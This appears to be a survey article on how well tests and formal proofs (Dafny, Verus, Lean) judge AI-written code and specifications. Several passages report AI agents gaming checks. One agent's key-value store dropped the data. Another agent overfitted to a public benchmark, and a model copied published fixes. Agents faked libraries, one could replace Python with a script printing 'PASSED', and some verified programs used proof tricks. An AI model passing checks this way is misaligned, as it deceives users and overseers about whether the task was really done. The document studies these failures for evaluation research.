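A test suite's true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong programs it rejects, depends on which wrong programs the researchers collected. For the rebuilt judge suites, people wrote most of them. He and colleagues found that models make a different mix of mistakes, including more programs that are too slow. A suite that is bad at catching slow programs would therefore have a lower TNR on those models' programs than on human ones. The difference may not always go that way. AutoCode's tests accepted a smaller share of wrong model-written programs than of wrong human ones, though on different problems.

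An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the mistakes used to select tests can strongly affect which faulty programs those tests catch. The researchers cut their large HumanEval suite down to a small number of tests per task in several ways. One version kept just enough tests to catch small bugs that they had planted in correct programs, such as a "<" changed to "≤" (a technique called mutation testing). Another kept enough to catch the wrong programs written by models other than the one under evaluation. The full suite had exposed 20 faulty GPT-4 programs. The first version caught nine of them with about 11 tests per task, and the second caught 16 with about 14. GPT-4's mistakes evidently had more in common with other models' mistakes than with the planted bugs. The experiment did not include mistakes made by people, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

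*SWE-ABS* (2026) builds on the same idea for SWE-bench. Its method generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them.

Training a model on test results changes the mix of mistakes again. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 are right, and the tests reject 360 of the 400 wrong ones. The TNR, the share of wrong programs that the tests reject, is 90%. Training rewards passing, so it pushes the model to fix the 360 programs that fail but not the 40 wrong ones that already pass. If 320 of the 360 become right, 80 wrong programs remain and the tests reject only 40 of them, so the TNR drops to 50% even though the tests haven't changed. The share of accepted programs that are wrong still falls, from about 6% to 4%, because the model is right much more often.

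The outcome is worse if the model learns to pass the tests without solving the task, a risk that Amrollahi and colleagues warn of. If half of those 320 programs become correct and the other half pass the tests but are still wrong, 21% of accepted programs are wrong.

Searching for a program can have the same effect without any training. Krentsel and colleagues point out that when an agent revises its code against a fixed set of tests, every failure and score gives it information about what those tests reward. Luu, in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a regular-expression engine (software that searches text for patterns) with access to a public benchmark. The engine became heavily fitted to that benchmark, and its speed on a second, hidden benchmark became acceptable only after the agent learned that the hidden benchmark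 existed.

Kang (2025) reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that among the machine-written kernels (small programs for graphics chips) from the company Sakana AI that the KernelBench benchmark had graded as correct, 31% were wrong. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) compares six coding models on building whole projects and finds that they did consistently better on the public tests than on an enhanced set. Part of that gap may be due to harder tests, so it doesn't by itself show that the models had fitted their programs to the public ones.

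### Passing the tests and dropping the requirement

Tests often leave out things a project needs. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a manual review of 15 code changes written by an AI agent. The changes that passed all the human-written tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work, on average, before a project could accept them. The sample is small, and projects require more than functional correctness. In other cases, though, the agent's program passed because it left out the main thing it was supposed to do.

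Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its test values from a predictable pattern, so the agent's version kept only the pattern's starting number and recalculated each value on request. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells the case from a talk by Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, and notes that the requirements did not include keeping whatever values users supplied.

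This program's failure rate in the sampling formula was zero on the benchmark's values and would be close to 100% on a user's own data. The program would have passed a million more tests from the same generator, but a single unpredictable value would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

Better inputs don't always help, because the score itself can be at fault. In another case from Krentsel and colleagues, an optimiser had to spread the load evenly in a type of AI model that divides its work among many sub-networks, called experts. The score did not require every expert to take a share, so the optimiser improved its score by sending some experts no work.

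Agents can also pass tests without writing their own solution. During the SWE-Bench Pro audit, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. When they blocked access to the site, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. A copied fix may work, but it is weak evidence that the model could have written it. Without network access, some agents altered downloaded libraries or supplied fake versions of them, and neither change appeared in the patch. The researchers also showed that an agent could get full marks without editing any source code, by replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED". They now apply each patch to a clean copy of the project and run the tests there.

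Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines a case that also involves formal proof. GenDB-V is a database engine written by AI agents, and its makers present it as fully verified and 22 to 61 times faster than two leading engines. Much of the gain comes from data structures that the agents designed for the benchmark's queries and that the engine fills in before the timing starts. A second mode without these structures is about three times faster than its rivals. But the agents wrote the benchmark's numbering scheme into that mode's code, such as the fact that customer number $k$ is always in row $k-1$, which makes one slow query very fast. The code checks whether the data follow that scheme, so its answers may be right on other data too, but it may not be as fast.

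## How a proof covers every input, and when no proof is found

A tester checking the largest-number program can always think of another list to try. A proof covers every list in a few short steps because it reasons about a single pass of the loop, and that reasoning is the same however long the list is.

### Proving the right program

In the right program, `m` is the running maximum. Let $i$ be the number of elements the loop has checked so far, and number the elements $a[0], a[1]$ and so on. The loop invariant is:

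$$m \in a \;\wedge\; \forall k < i.\; a[k] \le m$$

In words, $m$ is in the list, and no element checked so far exceeds it.

Before the first pass, $i = 0$ and $m = a[0]$. The precondition rules out the empty list, so $a[0]$ exists and $m$ is in the list. The second half of the invariant holds because the loop has not checked anything yet.

Suppose the invariant holds before some pass, and the next element is $x = a[i]$. If $x > m$, the program sets $m$ to $x$. The new $m$ is in the list because $x$ is. No earlier element exceeds it, since none exceeded the old $m$ and $x$ is larger than the old $m$. If $x \le m$, the program doesn't change $m$, so $m$ is still in the list, and $x$ doesn't exceed it either. In both cases the invariant holds again with one more element checked.

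The loop ends when $i = |a|$. The second half of the invariant then covers the whole list, and the two halves together are exactly the postcondition.

So far, the argument shows that the answer is right if the loop ends, but not that the loop ends. The number of elements left to check, $|a| - i$, falls by one on each pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop must stop. This assumes that the loop does not change the list. If each pass also appended a number, the Python program would never reach the end of the list.

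Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. *Loop invariants* describes one method, replacing a fixed quantity in the postcondition with one that changes as the loop runs. Here, "no element of the whole list exceeds the result" becomes "no element among the first $i$ exceeds $m$".

According to Purdue University's course slides *Loop Invariants and Introduction to Dafny* (2025), a loop invariant must be weak enough to follow from the precondition, strong enough to imply the postcondition, and stay true after each pass through the loop. If a programmer leaves "$m$ is in the list" out of the invariant, the rest is still true on every pass, but it no longer implies that the result is in the list, so the proof fails even though the program is still correct.

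### Where the proof of the wrong program breaks

The wrong program starts $m$ at 0. The argument about a single pass still holds because it does not use the starting value. The argument about the end also holds. The proof fails before the first pass, where 0 must be in the list, because the precondition guarantees only that the list is not empty.

A weaker invariant, "either $m$ is 0 or $m$ is in the list", is true at the start and stays true on every pass. But at the end it guarantees only that the result is 0 or in the list, which is less than the postcondition requires. No other invariant can work either. On the list [-3, -1, -2], the program finishes with $m = 0$, which violates the postcondition. Any invariant that is true at the start and stays true on every pass is also true at the end of this run, so it cannot imply the postcondition.

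The weaker invariant works if the precondition also requires the list to contain a number that is zero or above. If $m$ ends at 0, that number cannot exceed $m$, so it must be 0, which means 0 is in the list.

### Solvers and kernels

In Dafny, the programmer writes the specification and the invariant beside the code:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
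  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    decreases |a| - i
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, the `ensures` lines are the postcondition, and `decreases` names the quantity that falls on each pass. Dafny turns all this into verification conditions, which are logical formulas that together imply that the program meets its specification. This one, slightly simplified, covers a pass that finds a larger number:

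$$i < |a| \,\wedge\, m \in a \,\wedge\, (\forall k < i.\; a[k] \le m) \,\wedge\, a[i] > m \;\Rightarrow\; a[i] \in a \,\wedge\, \forall k < i+1.\; a[k] \le a[i]$$

Others cover the start of the loop, the passes that change nothing, the end of the loop, and termination. One checks that the program never reads past the end of the list. None of them contains a loop, because the invariant replaces it.

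Dafny sends the conditions to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that reasons about formulas involving things such as numbers and lists. The solver looks for values that would make a condition false. If it can show that none exist, the condition holds.

For the wrong program, the condition at the start is that every non-empty list contains 0. The list [1] makes this false, yet the program correctly returns 1 for that list. So even when a condition is definitely false, this shows only that this proof doesn't work. The input that makes the condition false may not be one on which the program goes wrong.

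Verus applies the same approach to Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Verus requires more detail than Dafny. Rust's integers have a fixed size, whereas Dafny's have no limit, and the programmer often has to write out conversions between Rust's integers and mathematical ones. Leaving out a conversion can make verification fail even when the reasoning is sound.

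Lean, a programming language and proof checker that mathematicians also use, needs an explicit proof. The author usually writes it as a series of commands called tactics, such as "split into cases" or "simplify". The tactics build a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

How someone writes a program can make it much harder or easier to prove correct. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) solves the largest-number task in Lean in two ways. The first program compares the first number with the largest of the rest, which it finds by calling itself. Its proof follows the same pattern. The second carries a running maximum through the list, as the Python program does. Its code is shorter, but its proof is almost twice as long because it needs an extra lemma. The lemma establishes that if the running maximum starts at $s$, the result is the largest of $s$ and the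 numbers in the list. The wrong program starts at 0, so it computes the largest of 0 and the numbers in the list.

A "verified" result from Dafny or Verus depends on the tool generating the right conditions and the solver reasoning about them correctly. Zhao and colleagues describe solvers such as Z3 as massive programs with a known history of bugs. In Lean, a bug in a tactic should at worst produce a bad proof, which the kernel rejects, so users have to trust far less code.

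A second kernel can reduce the risk further. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, ran an independently written kernel on several hundred proofs by AI agents. The only rejections concerned assumptions that the proofs had inherited from the software projects they were about. Such assumptions need a separate check because Lean still compiles a file, with a warning, when its author writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lwin therefore lists every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that each theorem depends on.

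### When no proof turns up

A proof attempt can fail even if the program is right, because the specification may be too strong. According to Zhao and colleagues, Harmonic, which makes the theorem prover Aristotle, reported errors in 10% of the specifications in Verina, a set of Lean tasks. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 larger Lean projects, is corrected when a machine-checked result shows that a specification cannot be satisfied.

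A proof attempt can also fail because the search is too weak, even if the specification is fine. A solver may run forever or return "unknown", and neither outcome shows whether the code meets its specification. More attempts often help. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the share of Dafny tasks that Gemini 3 Flash solved almost tripled over 15 rounds of correcting its work from error messages, so most of the tasks it eventually solved had failed on the first try.

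Some failures have nothing to do with logic. Lwin found 229 recorded failures that came from login errors. In a separate batch, 16 tasks were recorded as unproved because an expired password or a spending limit had stopped the model from running at all. When Lwin reran one group of five, all five succeeded.

Better tools can reduce these failures but not remove them. Amrollahi and colleagues cite a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice, which implies that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about what programs do. They present this as a limit on testing that proof avoids because someone supplies a proof for the particular program. This is true of checking a proof, but searching for one automatically is subject to the same limit. They acknowledge that some correct programs may have no proof within a given logic, library or search budget.

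To refute a program is to prove that some permitted input gives a wrong output. For the program that starts at 0, the list [-1] is such an input. It is permitted because it isn't empty, and the output is wrong because the program returns 0, which is not in the list. A refutation like this is much like a failed test, with a proof that the input is permitted and the output is wrong.

### A bug that one line can catch

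SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a function that generates the derangements of a list, which are the reorderings that leave no element in its original place. For example, the only derangement of [0, 1] is [1, 0]. An old version of the function was meant to keep only the candidates that differed from the original list at every position, but it mistakenly compared them with a sorted copy. If the list was already in order, the copy was identical and the output was right, and the code passed SymPy's tests.

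Amrollahi and colleagues modelled the filter in Lean and gave it a one-line specification. For every list $a$ and candidate $p$:

$$\text{the filter accepts } p \;\Rightarrow\; \forall k.\; p[k] \ne a[k]$$

They proved that the corrected filter satisfies this and that the old one does not. The counterexample is $a = [1, 0]$ with the same list as the candidate. Both elements are in their original places, so the filter should reject the candidate. But the old filter accepts it because it differs from the sorted copy, $[0, 1]$, at both positions. The old filter also rejects $[0, 1]$, the only right answer, because it matches the sorted copy.

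The specification deliberately does not define which candidates the filter must accept, so a filter that rejected everything would satisfy it. The researchers wanted it only to separate the buggy code from the fix. They did the same for five other bugs from SWE-bench projects, including a machine-learning routine that returned a single number instead of a list when the data had just one feature. The Lean files have a median length of 28 lines.

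These examples are weaker evidence than they may appear. The researchers wrote the specifications from bug reports, so they already knew what to look for, and they chose the six clearest cases from about 20 attempts. A test that ran the filter on both orderings of [0, 1] and checked the same rule would also have caught the SymPy bug. The proof is useful for the corrected filter because it shows that the rule holds for every list.

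### The experiment with both kinds of proof

Amrollahi and colleagues also measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 could prove their own programs right or wrong. They used all 189 Verina tasks and 153 tasks from VeriBench, another Lean benchmark. The VeriBench tasks include adapted HumanEval tasks, classical algorithms and security problems. Each task in both sets has a specification and a set of tests.

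For each task, the model saw the specification and wrote one program, with up to three retries if Lean rejected the code. The researchers ran the tests on every program that compiled. If the program passed, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, and saw Lean's error messages after each one. If all of those failed, it had up to 50 attempts to refute the program. Every task therefore ended in one of five outcomes:

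| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tests, proved correct | 29 (15.3%) | 1 (0.7%) | 35 (18.5%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Passed tests, refuted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed tests, undecided | 113 (59.8%) | 59 (38.6%) | 101 (53.4%) | 43 (28.1%) |
| Failed tests | 10 (5.3%) | 61 (39.9%) | 8 (4.2%) | 52 (34.0%) |
| Did not compile | 37 (19.6%) | 32 (20.9%) | 45 (23.8%) | 57 (37.3%) |

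Between 28% and 60% of all outputs passed the tests but were neither proved nor refuted. Of the 382 programs that passed, the models proved 66 (17%) correct and left 316 (83%) undecided.

The lack of refutations might mean that all the undecided programs were correct, or that some were wrong and the models failed to prove it. Refuting a program can be hard, because the model has to guess a suitable input and then prove that the program breaks the specification on that input. Amrollahi and colleagues think it more likely that all the programs were correct, since the tasks are simple and the models strong. They found no errors in the cases they inspected, and they accept that most of the undecided programs are probably correct.

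Going by the formal verdicts alone, anywhere from zero to 83% of the programs that passed the tests could be wrong, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often tests accept wrong programs. The researchers argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs, because without one a user has no machine-checked reason to trust or reject the undecided programs.

Errors in the specifications would complicate the first explanation. If Harmonic was right about the errors in Verina, and some of them made specifications too strong, even sensible programs would violate those specifications. The models would then have missed refutations that existed.

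The set-up probably also kept the number of proofs down. Each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), which is not much room for a long Lean proof. The model couldn't rewrite a program once it had passed the tests, even if another version would have been easier to prove. Aristotle, a specialised prover, had already done much better on Verina. Harmonic reported in 2025 that it had proved 96.8% of the benchmark's tasks, as Zhao and colleagues note. Aristotle's task was easier in one way, because the benchmark supplied the programs. But the result suggests that most of the specifications were provable, at least for a suitable program.

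The result of one proof per model on VeriBench may partly reflect the benchmark. Stanford University's project page, *VeriBench*, describes a later version with 884 tasks. It gives a rate of about 0.57 for theorems in the reference solutions that have `sorry` in place of a proof. If the earlier version had similar gaps, the models were attempting some theorems that the benchmark's makers had not proved.

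### How fast the rates have changed

The experiment used models from late 2025 and early 2026, and success rates have risen a great deal since. Earlier results are available for "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and tried nine models on most of them, usually with five attempts per task. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model for each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

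Not all of these successes show that the code does what was intended. In a sample that Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand, about 9% of the solved tasks had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had been badly translated from another language. The three languages also had different mixes of tasks, which partly explains the gap between Dafny and Lean.

Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to compare results in Dafny, Verus and Lean more fairly. It has 77 textbook algorithms, such as inserting into a balanced tree or finding the largest flow through a network, with matching specifications in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, which had fewer rounds of correction, solved 43%, 12% and 12%. In Lean, Gemini often cited lemmas that did not exist. In Verus, it often failed on syntax and types before reaching the logic.

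These percentages exclude programs that passed the verifier but used a trick, such as assuming a contradiction, or implemented a simpler algorithm than the task asked for. If those programs were included, Gemini's Dafny score would have been 56%.

Two of the benchmarks allow a comparison over time, since different groups have used the same Lean tasks. The table shows the best result for a single model in each study:

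| Study | Verina, 189 tasks | AlgoVeri, 77 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | 15.3% | – |
| Amrollahi and colleagues, 2026 | 18.5% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | – | 14.3% |
| Li and colleagues (*P³*), August 2026 | 77.2% | 48.1% |

Li and colleagues tested the models under different conditions. They allowed up to $30 and three hours per task, had the model plan the program and proof together before writing either, and let it change the program while working on the proof. Planning explains only a small part of the jump, because the best models still solved 72% of Verina and 39% of AlgoVeri without it. Their rule for success was stricter than the original Verina's, because each program also had to follow an instruction about which algorithm to use or how fast to run.

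By October 2026, agents could also prove most of the theorems in a test about existing software. Lwin gave them 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, whose theorems come from real Lean projects such as compilers and type systems. With no extra tools, Claude Code and Codex proved between 93 and 100, depending on the model and its settings. The number proved also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 93 in Codex but only 67 in OpenCode, another coding agent, at the same effort setting. The 26 extra failures in OpenCode are not evidence for or against the truth of the theorems.

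VeriContest is a benchmark of contest problems in Verus. GPT-5.5 had proved 13.95% of the supplied programs on its first attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) then reported proofs for all the problems in October.

Larger programming tasks remained difficult as of August. Li and colleagues took 108 tasks from real software libraries, each requiring several functions to work together. Their best result was 22%, with Claude Opus 4.7. Lwin's agents used newer models, which might do better on these tasks too.

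## Specifications that do not say what was wanted, and how tests expose them

In most of the experiments in the last section, the model received a specification and had to write a program that met it. But users usually start with a description in words, so the specification still has to be written, often by the model. In that case, the verifier checks the program against the model's interpretation of the task. If that interpretation is wrong, the program can do the wrong thing even though the proof is valid.

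### Five faults in one search task

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search task to illustrate several faults. The program receives a sorted list of $n$ numbers and a number $k$. It must return the first position of $k$ in the list, counting from 0, or -1 if $k$ isn't there. For the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the right answer is 1 when $k$ is 20 and -1 when $k$ is 24.

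| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | The specification gives only the types of the inputs and the output | Any program passes if it finishes and never reads outside the list |
| Postcondition always true | "The result is -1 or it is not -1" | The same |
| Postcondition too weak | "The result is between -1 and $n-1$" | A program that always returns -1 passes |
| Postcondition too strong | "The number at the returned position is $k$" | No output is acceptable when $k$ is missing, so even the right program fails |
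| Precondition excludes hard inputs | "Each number is larger than the one before" | A program that returns any position of $k$ passes, because no number can occur twice |

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) give the postcondition about the range as an example in *VeriEquivBench* and point out that a verifier would accept it. The flaw in the last row's precondition is harder to spot, since the precondition looks like a reasonable way to say "sorted". A program that returned 3 for the number 20 in the list above would be wrong, but the precondition excludes that list, so verification would not catch the error. In the extreme case, no input can satisfy the precondition, and every program passes.

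A postcondition that is too strong is often discovered when the proof fails, but the program may happen to satisfy it. Suppose the task had allowed any position of $k$, but the specification required the first. A program that returned the first position would pass, while the verifier would reject correct programs that returned a different one.

### Programs verified against almost nothing

Vempaty and colleagues found that nearly all the verified programs from one pipeline had no postcondition. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce the pipeline, which other researchers had published in 2025. The model writes each program in Dafny, and a compiler turns it into Python once Dafny has accepted it. The model made ten attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, and Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%). Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one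 that referred to the separate specification.

The results were similar on two sets of LeetCode-style tasks. Dafny accepted 97.2% of the programs in one set and 92.2% in the other. About 10% of those had a postcondition, and under 3% referred to the specification.

The likely reason is the format of the prompt. Its worked example has a method with no postcondition, followed by a main program full of `expect` statements, which compare outputs with the right answers. Dafny assumes during verification that these comparisons hold, and checks them only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern, so for most programs Dafny proved little more than that the program would finish without doing anything illegal, such as reading past the end of a list. Vempaty and colleagues object to using the 99.1% as a measure of verified code, but they don't consider the pipeline defective, since it did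 what its designers intended.

Most of the programs were probably right anyway, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's original tests. But only 1,270 attempts passed the larger EvalPlus suite, so at least 355 of the programs that Dafny had accepted, or 22%, failed it.

The 1.9% is the share of programs that pass a check for a name defined in the specification file, which doesn't show whether a specification is meaningful. For example, a program that doubles a number $x$ might carry the postcondition "the result equals $2x$" directly beside its code. That postcondition allows exactly one answer, but it would fail the check because it uses no name from the file. A rule named in the file would pass even if it were true of every output. The 5.3% is more informative, because a program with no postcondition can't have a useful one.

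Empty specifications seem to be much rarer when the prompt asks for a real one. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five models write specifications and proofs for 762 Verus tasks, using several pipelines. Of the 7,081 accepted results they evaluated, only 104 (1.5%) had a postcondition that was provably always true or a precondition that nothing could satisfy. The comparison with the Dafny experiment is rough because the models, tasks and language all differed, but it fits the explanation about the prompt.

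### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own pipeline, which writes and verifies programs in Dafny, then translates them into Rust. It rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the separate specification. On 208 basic programming tasks, it fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts, but 124 of those (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On 687 LeetCode problems from VeriContest, it fully verified 1,545 of 6,870 attempts, but 229 of those (14.82%) failed.

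A weak specification is only one possible cause of a failed test. The precondition might have excluded the input on which the program failed. The translation into Rust might have introduced a bug, or the code that passes data between the test and the program might have garbled it. The expected output might have been wrong, or the program might have run out of time. The totals don't show how often each cause occurred.

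Faulty specifications probably account for a good part of the failures, though. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) had specifications that also passed both a comparison of preconditions and Post2Exe, which runs the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Since so many programs that passed the tests had doubtful specifications, many of those that failed probably did too.

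Running the specification on each failed test could show where the failure came from. If the precondition allows the input and the postcondition accepts the program's wrong output, the specification is too weak. If the postcondition rejects that output, the proof should have ruled it out, so the fault probably arose in the translation or in the code around the program.

### Testing the specification before writing the program

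The same idea works before there is any program to check. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) describe LeetProof, a system that writes specifications, programs and proofs in Lean. A model first drafts a specification and about ten test cases, each with an input and its right output. Another call to a model reviews the draft. LeetProof then makes three checks on each test case:

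- The precondition allows the input.
- The postcondition accepts the right output.
- The postcondition rejects every other output.

Their example is a LeetCode problem. The program receives a list and must return true if the list is a rotation of numbers sorted in non-decreasing order. Rotating a list means moving some numbers from the front to the back, so [4, 1, 2, 3] is a rotation of [1, 2, 3, 4].

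To state this formally, the model defines a "drop" as a place where the next number is smaller, counting the first number as the one after the last. The list [4, 1, 2, 3] has one drop, from 4 to 1. The list [1, 3, 2] has two, from 3 to 2 and from 2 back round to 1, and it is not a rotation of a sorted list. In general, a list qualifies if it has at most one drop. Writing $D(a)$ for the number of drops in the list $a$, and $r$ for the result, an early draft had this postcondition:

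$$r = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; D(a) \le 1$$

The test case was [1, 2, 3], with the correct output true. The draft's precondition required more than one number, so it allowed this input. The postcondition accepted the output true because the list has one drop, from 3 at the end back to 1 at the start.

The only other possible output is false. The postcondition restricts the result only when the result is true, so it accepted false as well, and the third check failed. A program that always returned false would have satisfied this specification on every list. The model had written "implies" where it needed "if and only if":

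$$r = \text{true} \;\Leftrightarrow\; D(a) \le 1$$

The draft's precondition also wrongly excluded lists with a single number, which the problem allows. The test on [1, 2, 3] could not expose this error, but a test on [5] would have failed the first check.

A true-or-false task has only one wrong output to try. For other tasks, LeetProof tries random outputs and then slightly altered versions of the right one, such as a number with a little added or a list with an item deleted. This is property-based testing, in which a computer generates many cases and checks a general rule on each. Feng and colleagues also tried proving the checks, as Lahiri had done in Dafny, but found that even simple proofs took far too much effort in Lean.

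Once there is a program, Zeng and colleagues ask Dafny to prove that any output satisfying the specification must equal the program's output. Suppose a program returns the larger of $a$ and $b$, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least $a$. The proof fails because the postcondition also accepts many other numbers. The proof covers every input when it succeeds, but it would also succeed if the program and specification described the same wrong behaviour. To catch that, Zeng and colleagues have a model translate the specification back into ordinary language, so that the user can compare it with the original request.

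Models can often repair a specification once a test has exposed the fault. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports on 110 Dafny programs. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote postconditions that were too weak. Dafny still verified these programs, and the fault showed only when tests failed. Four specifications had subtler faults, either a precondition that was too weak or a postcondition that was too strong. The researchers added statements that Dafny should have been unable to prove, and reported an error to the model whenever Dafny proved one. The model then corrected all four specifications.

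### Faults in the benchmarks' own specifications

Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications with the reference specifications for 188 of the 189 Verina tasks. They report that 97.4% matched the intent of the task description. The theorem prover Aristotle proved 150 of them (80%) equivalent to the references. The researchers inspected the other 38 by hand:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
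| The reference specification was at fault | 16 |
| The preconditions differed, but both were reasonable | 14 |
| The description had more than one reasonable meaning | 3 |
| LeetProof's specification demanded more than the task did | 2 |
| LeetProof's specification was wrong | 3 |

Only the five tasks in the last two rows counted against LeetProof, so the 97.4% depends partly on the researchers' own judgement of 33 disagreements. The tests raised the figure only slightly, from about 96%, by catching two of the seven faulty specifications missed by the model that reviewed the drafts.

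The tests were more useful on the benchmarks. Feng and colleagues ran the three checks on the reference specifications in Verina and in CLEVER, another set of Lean tasks, using the test cases supplied with each. The checks exposed 13 faulty specifications in Verina after nine minutes of computing. Using Aristotle to compare specifications brought the total to 16, but took about eight hours. Those 16 are 8.5% of Verina's 189 specifications, close to the 10% that Harmonic reported. In 12 of them, the postcondition was too weak.

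In CLEVER, the checks found problems in 18 of 161 tasks (11.2%). Sixteen postconditions were too weak, one specification was possibly incorrect, and one reference program was faulty. The CLEVER and Verina teams acknowledged almost all of the faults found in the two benchmarks, and the Verina team had addressed 15 of those in its benchmark.

Ye and colleagues had at least two people review each Verina task and checked every reference specification against tests that it should reject, with a median of 12 per task. But a fixed list of tests contains only the wrong outputs that somebody thought of or a tool happened to produce, while LeetProof's random search tries many others.

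Other collections have similar problems. According to Zeng and colleagues, an earlier analysis found that 10% of the expert-written specifications in DafnySynthesis, a set of small Dafny tasks, were wrong. Their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

Models can sometimes help find these faults. One task that Wang and colleagues used was to return the smallest number in an array. The reference specification omitted the requirement that the result be in the array, the same clause missing from the University of Utah's `Max` method. Eleven accepted specifications, written by five models, included it and so did not match the reference. When the researchers added the clause to the reference, ten of the eleven matched.

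They used patterns like this and other warning signs to select 61 of their 762 references for review, and judged 36 of them possibly defective. That is 59% of the references they reviewed and 5% of the collection. The true rate for the collection could be higher, because they did not review the rest.

### What the tests can miss

All three wrong specifications that LeetProof produced were too strict in unusual cases. One applied an input limit to the output as well. None of the test cases broke the extra rules, so the tests passed.

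One model writes both the specification and the test cases, so if it misunderstands the task, both may contain the same mistake and agree with each other. Taking some test cases from the problem statement, as LeetProof does, reduces this risk but can't remove it. Tests also can't settle what an ambiguous description means, so somebody has to ask the user.

Checking that a specification rejects every output except the expected one also assumes that each input has only one correct output. If an input has several, the check would report a fault in a correct specification.

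Wang and colleagues measured how often tests miss a known change. They began with specifications that matched their references, and made a small change to the precondition or postcondition of each, such as deleting a clause or turning "at least 0" into "greater than 0". They kept 943 changed versions that Verus still accepted, then ran tests on them:

| Change | Versions | Caught by tests |
|---|---|---|
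| Stronger precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Weaker precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Weaker postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| Stronger postcondition | 72 | 0 |

The tests caught 82% overall but none of the stronger postconditions. Verus had already proved that the program met the stronger postcondition. The tests took their correct outputs from a reference program that presumably behaves the same way, so those outputs met it too. The extra requirement does no harm if each input has only one correct output, but if there are several, testers need correct outputs from other programs to expose it.

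Some of the other misses were avoidable. In one task, the researchers deleted the rule that $N$ must be greater than 0. Every invalid input in the tests also broke the rule that the list must have $N$ items, so the specification still rejected them all. A tester can avoid this by choosing invalid inputs that each break only one rule.

Ye and colleagues give an example of such tests. Removing the item at position 2 (counting from 0) from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong output [1, 2, 4] breaks only the rule about length. The wrong output [2, 2, 4, 5] breaks only the rule that earlier items stay the same, and [1, 2, 4, 4] breaks only the rule that later items move up by one. If any of the three rules were missing from the specification, one of these tests would show it.

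Passing the tests is only moderate evidence that a specification matches its reference. Wang and colleagues evaluated 7,081 accepted results, and the tests rejected 23.6% of them. Of the 4,749 that passed every test, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The other 36.8% are not all wrong, because some references are faulty and Verus can fail to prove that equivalent specifications are equivalent.

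### How well models write specifications

In 2026, several groups measured how often a model's specification accepts every right test case and rejects every wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues asked for Verus specifications for 581 Codeforces problems. They took their hardest test cases from the site's hacks, which are inputs that users submit to break each other's programs. The precondition had to reject any hack input that Codeforces had refused as invalid. When the input was valid, the attacked program's output served as an example of a right or wrong answer, depending on the judge's verdict.

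*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) asks models to write preconditions and postconditions as Python functions. It uses LeetCode's judge to determine which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct, and it collects wrong outputs from faulty programs that models had written. It also uses 500 issues from real Python projects.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used HumanEval and Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, to test specifications. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted every correct output and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested postconditions for 420 functions from open-source projects. Each postcondition had to hold for the real code and fail for every version the researchers had put a bug in.

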